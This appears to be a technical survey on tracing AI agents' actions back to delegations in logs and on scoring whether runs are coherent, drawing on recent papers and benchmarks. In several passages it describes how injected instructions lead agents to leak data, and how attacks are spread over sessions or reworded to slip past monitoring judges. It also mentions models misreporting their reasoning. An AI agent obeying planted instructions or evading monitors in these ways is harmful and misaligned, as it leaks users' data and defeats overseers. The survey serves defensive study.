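Even if each run has one line of each kind, an analyst can sort these lines into two runs in eight different ways. But agents sometimes repeat a step, so the manager's run might have sent both emails and the clerk's run none. That reading would raise no suspicion, because the manager did ask for an outside email. The analyst can object to the second email only after learning that it came from the clerk's run.

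### Why several answers can fit one log

Mishra and Sharad study this problem for delegations, which are grants of authority to an agent. One delegation can cover many runs. For example, if a manager tells the agent to deal with the auditor's questions all quarter, the agent may act on that delegation on twenty different days.

In their example, one agent holds two delegations, d₁ and d₂, over overlapping periods. The log contains six events from a file store (Drive), a chat service (Slack) and an internal wiki (Confluence). Each event has a trace label, which shows the chain of software calls it came from.

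| Event | Action | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Read a file in Drive | A |
| e₂ | Read a message in Slack | B |
| e₃ | Read a file in Drive | A |
| e₄ | Read a page in Confluence | B |
| e₅ | Post a message in Slack | B |
| e₆ | Write a file in Drive | A |

The two assignments that Mishra and Sharad offer both fit this log, but they are the same assignment. In one, d₁ covers everything in trace A, and in the other, d₁ covers everything in Drive, with d₂ covering the rest in both. The events in trace A are exactly the Drive events (e₁, e₃ and e₆).

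The example is easily fixed by having d₁ cover e₁, e₃ and e₅ instead, so that the delegation that read two Drive files also posted to Slack. An investigator would want to check that post for leaked file contents. But the log would be identical if the events divided by trace, in which case the delegation that posted to Slack never opened Drive.

The general proof doesn't depend on the example. Let E be the set of logged events, R the causal links between them, and attr the fields of each event, such as actor, action and resource. Let M be the true assignment of events to delegations. The logging system is then a function F:

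F(E, R, attr, M) = (E, R, attr)

F takes M, the assignment of events to delegations, as input, but its output, the log, does not record M. For any log with at least two events, at least two different assignments, M and M′, produce the same output, so software that works only from that output cannot determine which one is true. With six events and two delegations that each have at least one event, 2⁶ − 2 = 62 assignments fit the log.

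The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that no field in the log depends on the delegation. The proof therefore stops applying once events carry a delegation identifier. Mishra and Sharad use the result to argue for adding one.

The proof also doesn't rule out good guesses about which actions belong to the same run. When an agent handles one request at a time, a gap of several minutes in the log probably separates two runs, and a SIEM's correlation windows rely on such gaps. Guesses get worse as requests overlap, so they are least reliable for the busiest agents.

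### Session numbers and traces

Mishra and Sharad explain why the obvious remedy, giving every event from one conversation with the agent the same session number, isn't enough. If the support agent asks a separate mailing agent to send the summary, the mailing agent starts a new session with a different number. A task that fails and restarts can also get two numbers. And a plain number doesn't record that one session started another, so an analyst who finds the mailing agent's session can't trace it back to the clerk.

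OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how a request passes through software, supplies some of the missing links between actions. It records each operation as a "span" with its own ID, the ID of the span that caused it and the ID of the whole trace. An analyst can use these IDs to draw a tree from the first request to the last database call, provided that every program along the way passes them on.

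A trace groups events by cause, so it may not match the set of actions taken under one delegation of authority. An agent acting under one delegation may start several searches in parallel, or retry one the next day, and produce a separate trace each time. A trace may also include a step that the agent took under someone else's authority. In another example from Mishra and Sharad, an agent reads two documents, searches a chat channel, posts a draft there and writes a report. Each of these five events has its own trace, so grouping them by trace gives five tasks, while grouping by tool gives two and grouping by time gives one.

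In the simulation, the median delegation that searched several tools in parallel left a trace in 35 unconnected pieces, and the median one with many retries left 55. A workflow with several cooperating agents left only one, because the simulation happened to give each such delegation a single connected trace. These numbers depend on how the simulation generates traces, so they don't show how badly traces break up in real companies.

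A team could send a delegation number with each request using baggage, OpenTelemetry's facility for carrying extra data. Mishra and Sharad object that baggage carries the number but doesn't define who may issue it, how a sub-agent's number relates to its parent's, or what a missing number means. A firm could write those rules itself and still use OpenTelemetry to carry the number, so their objection applies to using OpenTelemetry without such rules.

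The usual traces also leave out much of what an investigator needs. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested this on 120 harmless runs and 120 runs with a planted fault. The faults included injected instructions, sub-agents that exceeded the authority passed to them, and approvals that an agent used again after the software had undone the approved step. The two researchers, who work at Google, compared three kinds of record:

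| Record | Faulty runs found | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans for generative AI | 28 of 120 | 42 of 120 |
| Tool calls only | 20 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Their own record of what passes between the agent's prompt, memory and tools | 118 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the fields in their record, and the two match closely, so the 118 is a check that their software works, not an estimate of how well it would handle unfamiliar attacks. Their tests with fields removed are more useful. With the full record, they identified the exact step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs. That fell to 48.3% when they removed the links that show which inputs each output came from.

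### What a delegation record needs

Mishra and Sharad set out four requirements for a log from which an analyst can recover everything done under a delegation without guessing from timestamps. They also rate how well existing records meet each one:

| Requirement | Ordinary audit logs | OpenTelemetry traces |
|---|---|---|
| Every event carries a lasting delegation identifier | No | Partly: they can carry one but don't define it |
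| The log keeps delegations separate from traces | No | No |
| The log shows when one delegation grew out of another | No | No |
| All tools use the same terms for actions and resources | Partly | Partly |

They propose meeting all four with a gateway, a piece of software between the agent and its tools. When the clerk gives the agent a task, the gateway confirms who she is and issues a delegation identifier tied to her account. It attaches this identifier to all the agent's tool calls. Each sub-agent gets its own identifier, which the log records next to its parent's. The gateway also translates each tool's operations into common verbs, such as "read", "write" and "share". If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway writes "unknown" instead of leaving the field blank.

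The gateway has to issue the identifiers itself. If it accepted identifiers from the agent, a compromised agent could attribute its actions to another person's delegation.

With a gateway, the last two lines of the mixed log would look like this:

```
10:41:28  svc-support  email.send  external-recipient  allowed  del-manager-0916
10:41:31  svc-support  email.send  external-recipient  allowed  del-clerk-0916
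```

The analyst can now see that the clerk's delegation produced an outside email, which is a big improvement on eight unlabelled lines. In a small working deployment, the gateway added only 247 bytes to each event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. For the refund agent, with a thousand runs a day and four calls in each, the extra data comes to about one megabyte a day.

The identifier shows whose authority the agent used but not what that person asked for. The stranger's planted instruction appears under the clerk's name, just as her own request would. An investigator who doesn't know this might start by suspecting her.

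Mishra and Sharad suggest a check that doesn't need prompts. The SIEM lists the kinds of action and data that a delegation involves early on, and raises an alert if a serious new kind appears later without a fresh approval. In their example, a user asks for a summary of quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales file, searches customer records, opens a table of employees' pay, and then posts a detailed breakdown to a large chat channel. The check would flag the last two steps as serious new kinds of data and action.

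In the refund agent example, however, this check would probably flag run A as well as run B. Both start by reading tickets and end with an outside email that nobody approved separately. The firm could avoid the false alarm by recording that the manager's delegation covers outside emails. Somebody would then have to turn each request into a list of permitted actions, which is harder than attaching a number.

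Shah and Kathrotia would also record which approval an action relied on and how many times the agent has used that approval. If the manager approved one email and her run sends two, the delegation identifier links both to her, but only the count shows that the agent used the approval twice.

### How much the identifiers help

In their simulation, Mishra and Sharad compared ways of working out delegations without identifiers. It had 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. Grouping events by trace recovered only 6% of a typical delegation's events when the agent searched in parallel, and 4% when it retried often. Grouping by time recovered all of them in the typical case, but 79% and 68% at the fifth percentile. Mishra and Sharad also combined traces, sessions, time windows and accounts, which they consider close to current SIEM practice. This recovered everything. (Their discussion credits some of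 these figures to other methods than their results table does; the figures here follow the table.)

That last result is weak evidence against identifiers because recall is a poor measure here. Software that put every event in the firm into one group would also recover 100% of each delegation. The paper doesn't report how many unrelated events each group contained, but it does count the groupings that fit the log. For the combined method, the median count ranged from 1,107 to 107,718, depending on the workflow. This suggests that the method gathers the right events but can't separate them from others.

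The delegation identifiers inevitably scored perfectly because the gateway had recorded in the log which actions belonged together. The score covers only events that passed through the gateway, about 80% of tool calls in the simulation. An agent that reaches a tool by another route leaves no delegation record. Mishra and Sharad suggest keeping a list of all the firm's tools and noticing when one produces no events, but a tool that the task didn't need would also produce none.

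*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a signed log format with an optional field that links a system change to the agent task behind it. The format is intended for agents that read logs to diagnose faults, though the link would also help people who investigate agents. The signatures can prove that nobody altered or removed a record after the system accepted it, but He and Yu point out that this proves nothing about activity the logging software never observed.

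Grouping is also only the start of an investigation, because a correctly grouped run can still look harmless, as run B does. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical attack, in which hidden instructions in a software project's issue list make an agent leak a developer's cloud credentials and delete the project's history. The attack involves one user, one task and one delegation, so the actions clearly belong together, but the log still looks legitimate.

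*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph that shows why an agent acted by connecting each action to the inputs, goals and reasoning that came before it. The paper compares this graph with ordinary logging and tracing on six questions an auditor would ask, such as where a risk entered and why the agent acted. It rates logging as partly answering three of the questions, tracing as partly answering all six, and its own graph as fully answering all six.

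Part of that graph depends on the agent's stated reasoning, which may be wrong. Shah and Kathrotia warn that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so they have the software around the model write the record. This works well for inputs and approvals, which that software handles directly. The software can also save the model's reasoning, but it can't confirm that the reasoning led to the action.

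### Harm spread over many sessions

Related actions sometimes belong to different delegations. Mishra and Sharad consider an employee who wants to leak ten sensitive documents and splits the work into eleven delegations to the agent, ten that each read one document and one that shares the result. Each delegation looks small, but grouping the log by employee instead of by delegation would show them together. An unusual number of short delegations might also attract attention.

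Grouping by employee fails when related actions involve several people. A stranger could split an instruction across tickets that different clerks handle. An agent with long-term memory could also save harmful text in one session and act on it weeks later, when somebody else is using it. To connect the two events, the firm has to know where the memory came from. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the original conversation for as long as the memory entry exists, so that an investigator can trace a later action to its source.

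*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, by Ari Azarafrooz, introduces CSTM-Bench, a test set for such cases that covers 26 types of attack. In some, the attacker gradually wears down the agent's rules, or collects harmless facts that are confidential once combined. Others pass a secret through an innocent-looking summary so that it isn't recognised in a later session. Some contain text aimed at the model that reviews the sessions, not at the agent.

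The test set has two versions, or splits, of 54 scenarios each. A scenario is a series of sessions with one agent, plus a short policy for that agent. Each split has one scenario for each type of attack and 28 harmless ones. Half of the harmless scenarios are ordinary work, and the other half resemble attacks, for example a long series of routine approvals followed by one more request. An attack scenario has about 26 messages on average, usually one per session, and about four of those messages contain part of the attack.

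In the "dilution" split, the attack sessions sit among harmless ones. To make the "cross-session" split, Azarafrooz first had a model judge each session separately. It flagged 113 sessions in the attack scenarios. A stronger model then reworded them so that they sounded like authorised work, while keeping concrete details such as file names and web addresses. This worked for 90 of the 113. Afterwards, 12 of the 26 attacks had no session that the judge would flag. (The paper also gives this number as 14, but its results support 12.)

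### Three ways to read the sessions

Azarafrooz compared three readers, all built on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The per-session judge evaluates one session at a time, and a scenario counts as flagged if the judge flags any session in it. The full-log reader receives every incoming message in order and gives one verdict on the whole scenario. The memory reader also gives one verdict on the whole scenario, but it receives only the messages that a filter selects, up to 50.

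| Reader | Attacks found, dilution split | Attacks found, cross-session split | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, work that resembles an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full-log reader | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50-item memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The false alarms are the same in both splits because the rewording changed only attack scenarios.

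On the cross-session split, the judge's recall drops by 46% and the full-log reader's by 43%, which the abstract describes as roughly half. The judge's drop is unsurprising, since each session was reworded until the judge passed it or six attempts had failed. The full-log reader's drop is more interesting because the rewording wasn't tuned against it. But both readers use the same model, so they may share blind spots.

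The full-log reader, which reads all the sessions together, found five of the 12 attacks that the judge could no longer detect, but it missed six other attacks that the judge still caught from a single session. Length wasn't the problem, since even the largest scenario filled only about 15% of the model's context window. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to a few suspicious sessions carrying less weight among many that look like authorised work.

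The memory reader did best on the cross-session split and raised the fewest false alarms on both splits. Its filter converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far that list is from those of example messages that comply with the agent's policy. It keeps the furthest messages and shows them to the reader, most unusual first. If it has more than 50, it merges the most similar ones.

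But the longest attack scenario has 40 messages, so the 50-item memory never fills up on these attacks. The results therefore don't show that 50 items can replace a long history. The improvement must come from leaving out ordinary messages, from changing the order, or from the different instructions that Azarafrooz wrote for this reader. He acknowledges that he hasn't separated the effect of the filter from that of the instructions.

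The sample is also small. By the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, finding 19 of 26 attacks is compatible with a true rate between 54% and 86%, and finding 13 of 26 with a rate between 32% and 68%. Comparing the two readers attack by attack gives somewhat stronger evidence of a difference. On the cross-session split, the memory reader found seven attacks that the full-log reader missed, and the full-log reader found one that the memory reader missed. Two equally good readers would differ by at least that much by chance about 7% of the time.

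Azarafrooz describes his results as directional, and there are other reasons to treat them that way. The scenarios are synthetic. The readers and the model that did the rewording all belong to one model family, and he did not try to optimise the instructions. He works at Intrinsec AI, which publishes an open-source plug-in with a similar memory. He also tested a commercial version and left its results out of the paper.

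Each reader received a set of sessions from a single scenario, but a SIEM team would first have to decide which of a company's thousands of sessions to read together. An attacker can make this harder by using several accounts. In the one attack that the full-log reader found and the memory reader missed, the attacker changed identity between sessions.

### Do prompts hold more than logs?

Azarafrooz's argument for reading incoming text instead of logs rests on a result from information theory. Let G be the attacker's goal, P the incoming prompt, E what the agent and its tools then do, and L the log. If each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, they form a chain:

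G → P → E → L

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits that knowing Y tells you about X. For any such chain, the data processing inequality gives:

I(G; P) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L)

For example, suppose an attacker is equally likely to want refund data or payroll data, and the prompt names the one they want. The prompt then contains one bit of information about the goal. If the log records only "file.read, allowed", it contains no information about the goal. If the log also names the file, it may contain the full bit, but it can't contain more than the prompt did.

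The inequality still holds when a firm logs its prompts, but it is then no longer an argument against logs. A log that includes P contains at least as much information about G as P does, and by the inequality it can't contain more, so the amounts are equal. The inequality is therefore a reason to keep prompts. Azarafrooz's separate objection, that a SIEM usually finds an attack too late to stop it, still applies.

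The chain also breaks if the attacker's influence bypasses the prompt, so for run B, P has to include the ticket as well as the clerk's request. Even then, it leaves out evidence that never passes through the agent, such as a web server's record of the address the stranger filed the ticket from.

The inequality also limits only what a perfect reader could learn. The memory reader's messages are selected from the full log, so they can't contain more information than it does. Yet the memory reader found six more attacks on the cross-session split. Removing irrelevant text can help an imperfect reader more than the lost information hurts it.

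The argument is least useful when there is no attacker. Suppose the manager always uses the same words to ask the agent to close the auditor's query today, and in one run out of ten the agent attaches the complete customer records. Let H be whether this happens. Since the prompt P is always the same, I(H; P) = 0, so a detector that read only the prompts could not tell which runs included the records. A log that lists attachments removes all the uncertainty about H, which is about 0.47 bits per run.

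## What it means for a run to be coherent

Once a firm can sort its log into runs, it can judge whether the steps in each run make sense together. To score this, a detector has to compare the run with its own internal order, past runs, the user's request, or the purpose for which the firm deployed the agent. The verdict on runs A and B depends on which comparison the detector uses.

| Compared with | Run A (manager's summary to the auditor) | Run B (planted request, summary to a stranger) |
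|---|---|---|
| Its own internal order | Fits | Fits |
| Past runs | Fits | Fits |
| The user's request | Fits | Does not fit |
| The agent's deployed purpose | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |

A run has a good internal order if each step uses what earlier steps produced and moves the work forward. Run B meets this standard. It competently carries out a task set by a stranger, and the order of its steps doesn't show who set the task.

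Comparing a run with past ones doesn't separate the two either, because the agent has often used the same tools in the same order. Repeating the task wouldn't help much. *GraphACM* (2026) measures how consistently an agent acts when it reaches equivalent states in repeated runs of one task, without using any record of which runs succeeded. But if the stranger's ticket were in the queue every time and the agent always obeyed it, the runs would still be consistent.

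The clerk never asked for an email to a stranger, so the user's request distinguishes the two emails, but the agent's deployed purpose may not. Suppose the firm describes the agent's job as handling refund tickets and writing to customers about them. The stranger filed a ticket, so an email to the stranger about refunds seems to fit that description, while the manager's email to an auditor does not. If the firm adds "preparing refund reports for outside parties" to the description, both emails fit.

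A run can also fit all four and still do harm. A dishonest manager could ask the agent to send the refund summary to a competitor, and the run would be orderly, ordinary, within the agent's job and what the user asked for. An agent that tells a clerk tomorrow's weather is acting outside its purpose but does no harm. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a detector that checks whether a run fits the task the user approved, and separately checks whether sensitive data reaches an untrusted destination and whether the agent gains privileges without authorization. The dishonest manager's run would pass the first check and fail the second, unless the competitor is on the list of trusted destinations.

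### Many valid runs for one task

Comparing a run with the user's request would be easy if each request had one correct run. It doesn't, because an agent can do the same job in several ways. For the manager's request, two of them are:

| Step | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the refund queue | Look up the auditor's address |
| 2 | Look up the auditor's address | Read the refund queue |
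| 3 | Write the summary | Write the summary |
| 4 | Email it to the auditor | Email it to the auditor |

Neither lookup depends on the other, so both orders produce the same file and the same email. Steps 3 and 4 can't change places, because the agent would be emailing a file that doesn't exist yet. A task that starts with five independent lookups has 5! = 120 equally good orders, even if the agent uses the same tools every time.

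El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, build this into their definition of drift, meaning an agent's departure from its task. For a task T, they define a set of valid runs:

G(T) = {X⁽¹⁾, X⁽²⁾, …}

A run completes the task if it is equivalent to at least one member of the set. Two runs are equivalent if they differ only in the order of independent reads, or if they reach the same final state through different tool calls. Drift begins at the first step where the run no longer matches the start of any valid run. (Read literally, the paper's formula is also true of every earlier step, so the onset has to be the last step that satisfies it.)

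For run B, T is the clerk's request to work through the refund queue. Many valid runs include reading the tickets and looking up customers, so the drift has not begun by step 2. Writing a summary file is probably the onset. But if some valid run also includes such a file, perhaps for the clerk's own records, the onset is the email instead. Someone therefore has to decide what belongs in G(T) before anyone can locate the onset.

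An agent can also return to its task after drifting. In run B, it might email the stranger and then close the tickets, as the clerk wanted. El Hamraoui and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although their method assumes that every step after the onset of drift is off-task. They also distinguish drift in which the agent only reads from drift in which it changes something. Software can deal with read-only drift by rolling the agent's message history back to an earlier step, but this doesn't unsend an email.

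No firm has a complete list of valid runs for each request, and El Hamraoui and colleagues don't construct one. Their software takes the suspected onset of drift from an outside detector, then works backwards, using a small language model to judge each step against the task. They tested it on 40 simulated office and household tasks with a planted instruction that led the agent only to read things. Goal completion was zero without the software and 27.5% with it, compared with 35.3% when there was no planted instruction. These results measure recovery after an outside detector has flagged the drift, so they are not evidence that the definition makes drift easier to detect.

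A benchmark can avoid listing every valid run by checking the result first. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) has one verified solution for each of its 18 tasks and uses it only to diagnose failures. A run that reaches the right final state by another route still counts as a success. For the refund agent, the final state would have to include the outbox. If it covered only the tickets, a version of run B where the agent went on to close them all would pass.

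### AgentLens: a score in four parts

*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) approximates the set of valid runs by merging several successful ones. Its score is designed for coding agents that fix bugs in real software projects. Benchmarks normally count a fix as a success if the project's tests pass, however the agent arrived at it. Sahoo and colleagues wanted to identify "lucky passes", where the agent guessed repeatedly until something worked or never checked its fix.

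Their software first labels each step as exploration (reading and searching), implementation (editing), verification (running tests) or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). It then merges five passing runs on the same bug into a branching map, in which each path from start to finish is a known solution. The run being scored is never part of its own map. The score has four parts:

| Part | What it measures | Scale | Weight |
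|---|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | How closely the run follows the best-matching path, in roughly the same order | 0–100 | 0.20 |
| Set coverage | The share of all steps in the map that the run includes, in any order | 0–100 | 0.15 |
| Coherence | Whether the run moves forward through the kinds of step, without backtracking or blind retries | 0–1 | 0.30 |
| Temporal profile | Whether the first, middle and last thirds of the run have the same mix of steps as the map | 0–1 | 0.35 |

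The last two are multiplied by 100 to put all four on the same scale. A run with parts of 80, 90, 0.9 and 0.8 scores:

0.20 × 80 + 0.15 × 90 + 0.30 × 90 + 0.35 × 80 = 16 + 13.5 + 27 + 28 = 84.5

The coherence part has its own formula. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is:

coherence = (forward + closing) ÷ (forward + closing + backtracks) × (1 − retries ÷ transitions)

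A transition is a move from one step to the next. A forward transition goes from exploration to implementation, for example, and a backtrack goes the other way. A closing transition leads to orchestration. Transitions between two steps of the same kind count toward the total number of transitions but not toward any of these three types.

The formula can apply to the refund agent if reads count as exploration, and writing a file or sending an email counts as implementation. Run B then has three transitions, one of them forward, with no backtracks or retries. Its coherence is 1 ÷ 1 × (1 − 0 ÷ 3) = 1, the maximum, and Run A's is also 1.

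Suppose the manager asks for another summary, which the agent produces in run C. It reads the queue, queries the customers and writes a file, then finds that the file covers the wrong quarter. It queries the customers again and tries to save a new file, but the old one is locked. It repeats the same command, which works on the second retry, then emails the correct summary to the auditor. Of the seven transitions, two are forward, one is a backtrack and two are blind retries. Run C's coherence is 2 ÷ 3 × (1 − 2 ÷ 7), or about 0.48. If the other three parts were equal, the leak in run B would score about 16 points out of 100 higher than this harmless run.

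### What the AgentLens tests support

Sahoo and colleagues chose the four weights by trying many combinations on 278 pilot runs and keeping the one that best separated passing runs from failing ones. The weights therefore reflect what predicts a successful bug fix. The exact values matter little, since changing any one weight by 0.05 lowered the AUROC by at most 0.006.

They then scored 1,815 other runs by agents built on eight language models. The score separated passing runs from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.766. Comparing each run only with its closest passing run gave a slightly higher AUROC, 0.805, but this method doesn't show where a run departed from the known solutions.

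In a separate study, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration. Their agreement was κ = 0.933, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence for the step labels, but it doesn't show that engineers would agree with the quality scores.

Sahoo and colleagues counted 122 of the 1,136 passing runs (10.7%) as lucky, using a second score that has different weights and adds ten points for passing the tests. Of the 122 runs, 15 were valid solutions that differed from the map. In one, the agent reproduced the bug, fixed it and tested the fix, but the run scored only 37 because it shared just 11.3% of the map's steps. Results also depend on which runs are merged. On one task, the average AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 1.00 across different sets of four passing runs.

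None of the four parts measures who receives data or whose instructions the agent is following. Sahoo and colleagues warn that a high-scoring run may still contain an insecure patch, and they advise against using the score to approve code automatically. The map may also include harmful steps. If an agent fixes a bug but also copies a password into a public file, and the tests don't check for that, the run passes and can become one of the known solutions. Later runs would then get credit for doing the same thing.

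The score might still detect some attacks, because an injected task could force the agent to backtrack when it returns to its original task. The experiments didn't test this, and an attack at the end of a run wouldn't cause any backtracking.

### AgentAudit: distance from an expected run

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) compares a run with an expected trace. Its Integrity Score, from 0 to 100, falls when the agent plans differently, uses tools it doesn't need or changes the order of its steps. For example, an agent that checks the weather before looking up a flight loses points even if its answer is correct. Slow tools also lower the score, so run A could lose points because the customer database was busy.

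It is hard to say what belongs in a valid run. For instance, another of the framework's ten scores, for tool selection, allows "reasonable auxiliary tools", with the example of checking the weather before booking a flight.

Integrity has the lowest weight of the ten scores, 0.06, because Nag and colleagues regard departures from the expected path as an indicator of quality rather than as errors in themselves. But if integrity is 29.9 or below, the total can't exceed 30. An agent with 100 on the other nine scores and 30 on integrity gets a total of 95.8, while the same agent with 29.9 on integrity gets 30.

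Nag and colleagues also sort runs into classes such as "unsafe compliance", where the agent understands a malicious instruction and carries it out. A run's class sometimes doesn't match its total score. On a task where an email contained an injected instruction, Claude Sonnet 5's run scored 91 and was classed as unsafe compliance. GPT-5's run on the same task scored 30 but was classed as "safe by incompetence", which covers agents that avoid harm because they don't understand the task. On a trip-planning task with no attack, both models scored at least 90 and were still classed as unsafe.

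The tests ran each model once on each task, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged every run, including its own, so a few odd results are unsurprising. Still, they suggest that a firm shouldn't read a high total as a sign that the agent resisted an attack.

### Retries, exploration and unfinished runs

Retrying after a temporary failure is often the right thing to do, though most people would probably count run C's repeated save command as a flaw. In Sahoo and colleagues' data, blind retries occurred in 46.0% of passing runs and 44.9% of failing ones, and were slightly more common in the best passing runs than in the lucky ones. A detector that only counts retries would miss the difference in wasted work, which averaged 2.7 steps per case in the best runs and 11.4 in the lucky ones.

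Exploration raises a similar problem, because an agent that opens a record it turns out not to need may be careful, lost or looking for something to steal. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for judging agents that operate a computer through its screen, scores exploration and redundant steps separately from progress on the task. This lets a reviewer see why a run scored badly, but somebody still has to decide how much exploration is too much for each task.

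Harmless runs also tend to diverge early. Yagubyan repeated identical tasks to measure how much agents vary and found that 60% of the divergence began in the first two steps. A detector that scores runs in progress to stop harm would have to use those early steps, where ordinary variation is greatest.

Both AgentLens and AgentAudit score finished runs. If a firm applied the AgentLens formula to run A after two of its four steps, coverage could be at most 50% on a four-step map. The temporal profile would also score worse, because the fragment ends with exploration while a finished run ends with implementation. A score for unfinished runs would need to compare them only with the beginnings of valid runs. By that standard, the first two steps of run B would count as a valid start on the clerk's task.

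### One bad step in a long run

A score for a whole run has to combine judgments about its steps, and the usual way is to average them. Wan and colleagues use this formula to reward agents during training:

R = S + (2 ÷ N) × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)

Here S is a score for the whole run, N is the number of steps and s₁ to s_N are the scores of the steps. If one step's score falls by 1 and S stays the same, R falls by 0.5 in a run of four steps but by only 0.02 in a run of 100. This may be acceptable for training, but it is a serious weakness for security, because an attacker's single email does the same damage however many harmless steps surround it. S could make up for this only if the judge detects the email.

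An experiment by Wan and colleagues suggests that judges become less accurate when they are shown more of a run. They took 123 runs in which a single screenshot was enough to decide whether the agent had finished its task, and always showed that screenshot to the judge, a small open model. As they added more screenshots from the same run, the judge's F1 score fell from 68% to 61%. Adding the same amount of meaningless imagery caused no such fall, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

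The alternative is to judge a run by its worst step. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for computer-use agents, counts a run as safe only if every step meets the safety criterion. This rule is strict with attacks, but it also makes false alarms more likely as runs get longer. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, independently of one another, would flag about 4% of harmless four-step runs (1 − 0.99⁴) and about 63% of harmless 100-step runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

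### Where human raters disagree

A developer who wants to test a coherence score needs people to say which runs are good. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), *ATBench* (2026) and *AgentBoundary* (2026), three other safety tests for agents, all report how well human raters agreed:

| Work | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *LPS-Bench* | Whether a run met a safety criterion written for that case | Two raters agreed on 210 of 216 runs |
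| *AgentBoundary* | How risky the tool calls were, from 0 to 3 | 91.5% exact agreement |
| Wan and colleagues | Whether a run completed its task | An independent expert matched 80.9% of the final labels |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* | Whether a run stayed within stated limits on authority and safety | Two raters agreed on 128 of 160 runs |
| *ATBench* | How an unsafe run went wrong | Three raters matched 60% to 72% of the final labels |
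| *AgentBoundary* | How likely a run was to complete its goal, from 0 to 3 | 49.6% exact agreement |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the number of possible answers differs and some answers may be much more common than others. Still, agreement was highest when raters had a specific criterion for each case and lowest when they judged broadly how well the run was going. On that broad question, almost a third of the paired ratings in *AgentBoundary* were at least two points apart on a four-point scale.

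People still disagree when they judge a smaller part of a run. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people each labelled 243 individual thoughts or actions. All three agreed on 165 and gave three different labels on 11. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two people sorted 198 outputs from phone-operating agents into safe, unsafe and failed attempts. Their estimated agreement was between κ = 0.69 and 0.85.

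Whether a run makes sense is not quite the same question as any of these and is vaguer than most of them, so raters would probably agree on it less often than they did on safety. Lower agreement would limit how much improvement a developer could show in an automated judge. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, an automated judge matched individual human labels 78.1% of the time, almost as often as the humans matched each other. A better judge might not score noticeably higher against labels like these.

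Test sets also tend to leave out the hardest cases. *LPS-Bench* excluded the six disputed runs when it compared its automated judge with people, and Wan and colleagues discarded seven cases that reviewers couldn't settle. *AURA-Eval* dropped eight samples, four because several labels were defensible and four because the scenario contained no clear user request. These are sensible choices for a benchmark, but a firm has to monitor its agents even when the user's request is unclear.

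## Comparing a run with past runs

A firm that logs its agents' tool calls can compare new runs with past ones without asking anyone what the agent was supposed to do. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between detectors that use earlier runs to learn what is anomalous and monitors that judge a run in context, for example against its goal. The detectors resemble account baselines, except that they profile runs instead of an account's overall activity.

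### Short sequences of system calls

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) proposed comparing a program's run with its past runs to detect break-ins through programs that have full administrator rights, such as the mail program sendmail. These programs act by making system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open or read a file. A complete sequence of calls rarely repeats exactly, but Forrest and colleagues found that short stretches of it hardly vary. They recorded which calls followed which within a short window, then counted the pairs in a new run that were missing from the record.

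The method works the same way on the refund agent's tool calls. Suppose the firm records one normal run of five calls: ticket.read, db.query, file.write, email.send, ticket.close. If the software looks two calls ahead, the record is:

| Call | Next call | Call after that |
|---|---|---|
| ticket.read | db.query | file.write |
| db.query | file.write | email.send |
| file.write | email.send | ticket.close |
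| email.send | ticket.close | (none) |

Suppose a planted instruction makes the agent send a second email instead of closing the ticket. The run now has two pairs that are not in the record: file.write with email.send two places later, and email.send with another email.send right after it. A trace of L calls with a lookahead of k contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. With five calls and a lookahead of two, that is 2 × (5 − 1.5) = 7 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 2/7, or about 29%. Run B's four calls are the same as the first four in the record, so its mismatch rate is zero.

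For sendmail, Forrest and colleagues built the record from 112 test messages that covered as many normal variations as they could think of. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 different entries. With a window of 11 calls, successful attacks had mismatch rates between 0.3% and 5.3%.

The 0.3% came from an attack that used a built-in feature of older versions of sendmail, a mail address that unpacked any file sent to it. A stranger could use it to overwrite files that everyone had permission to change. A harmless fault in which two accounts kept forwarding mail to each other had a mismatch rate of 2.3%, so any threshold low enough to catch the attack would also have flagged the mail loop.

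In their 1996 paper, Forrest and colleagues didn't set a threshold or measure false alarms on a working mail server, though Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji later collected normal behaviour from live use as well. Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss attacks in which the program makes only its usual calls, and intruders who use another person's account. Run B is similar to both cases.

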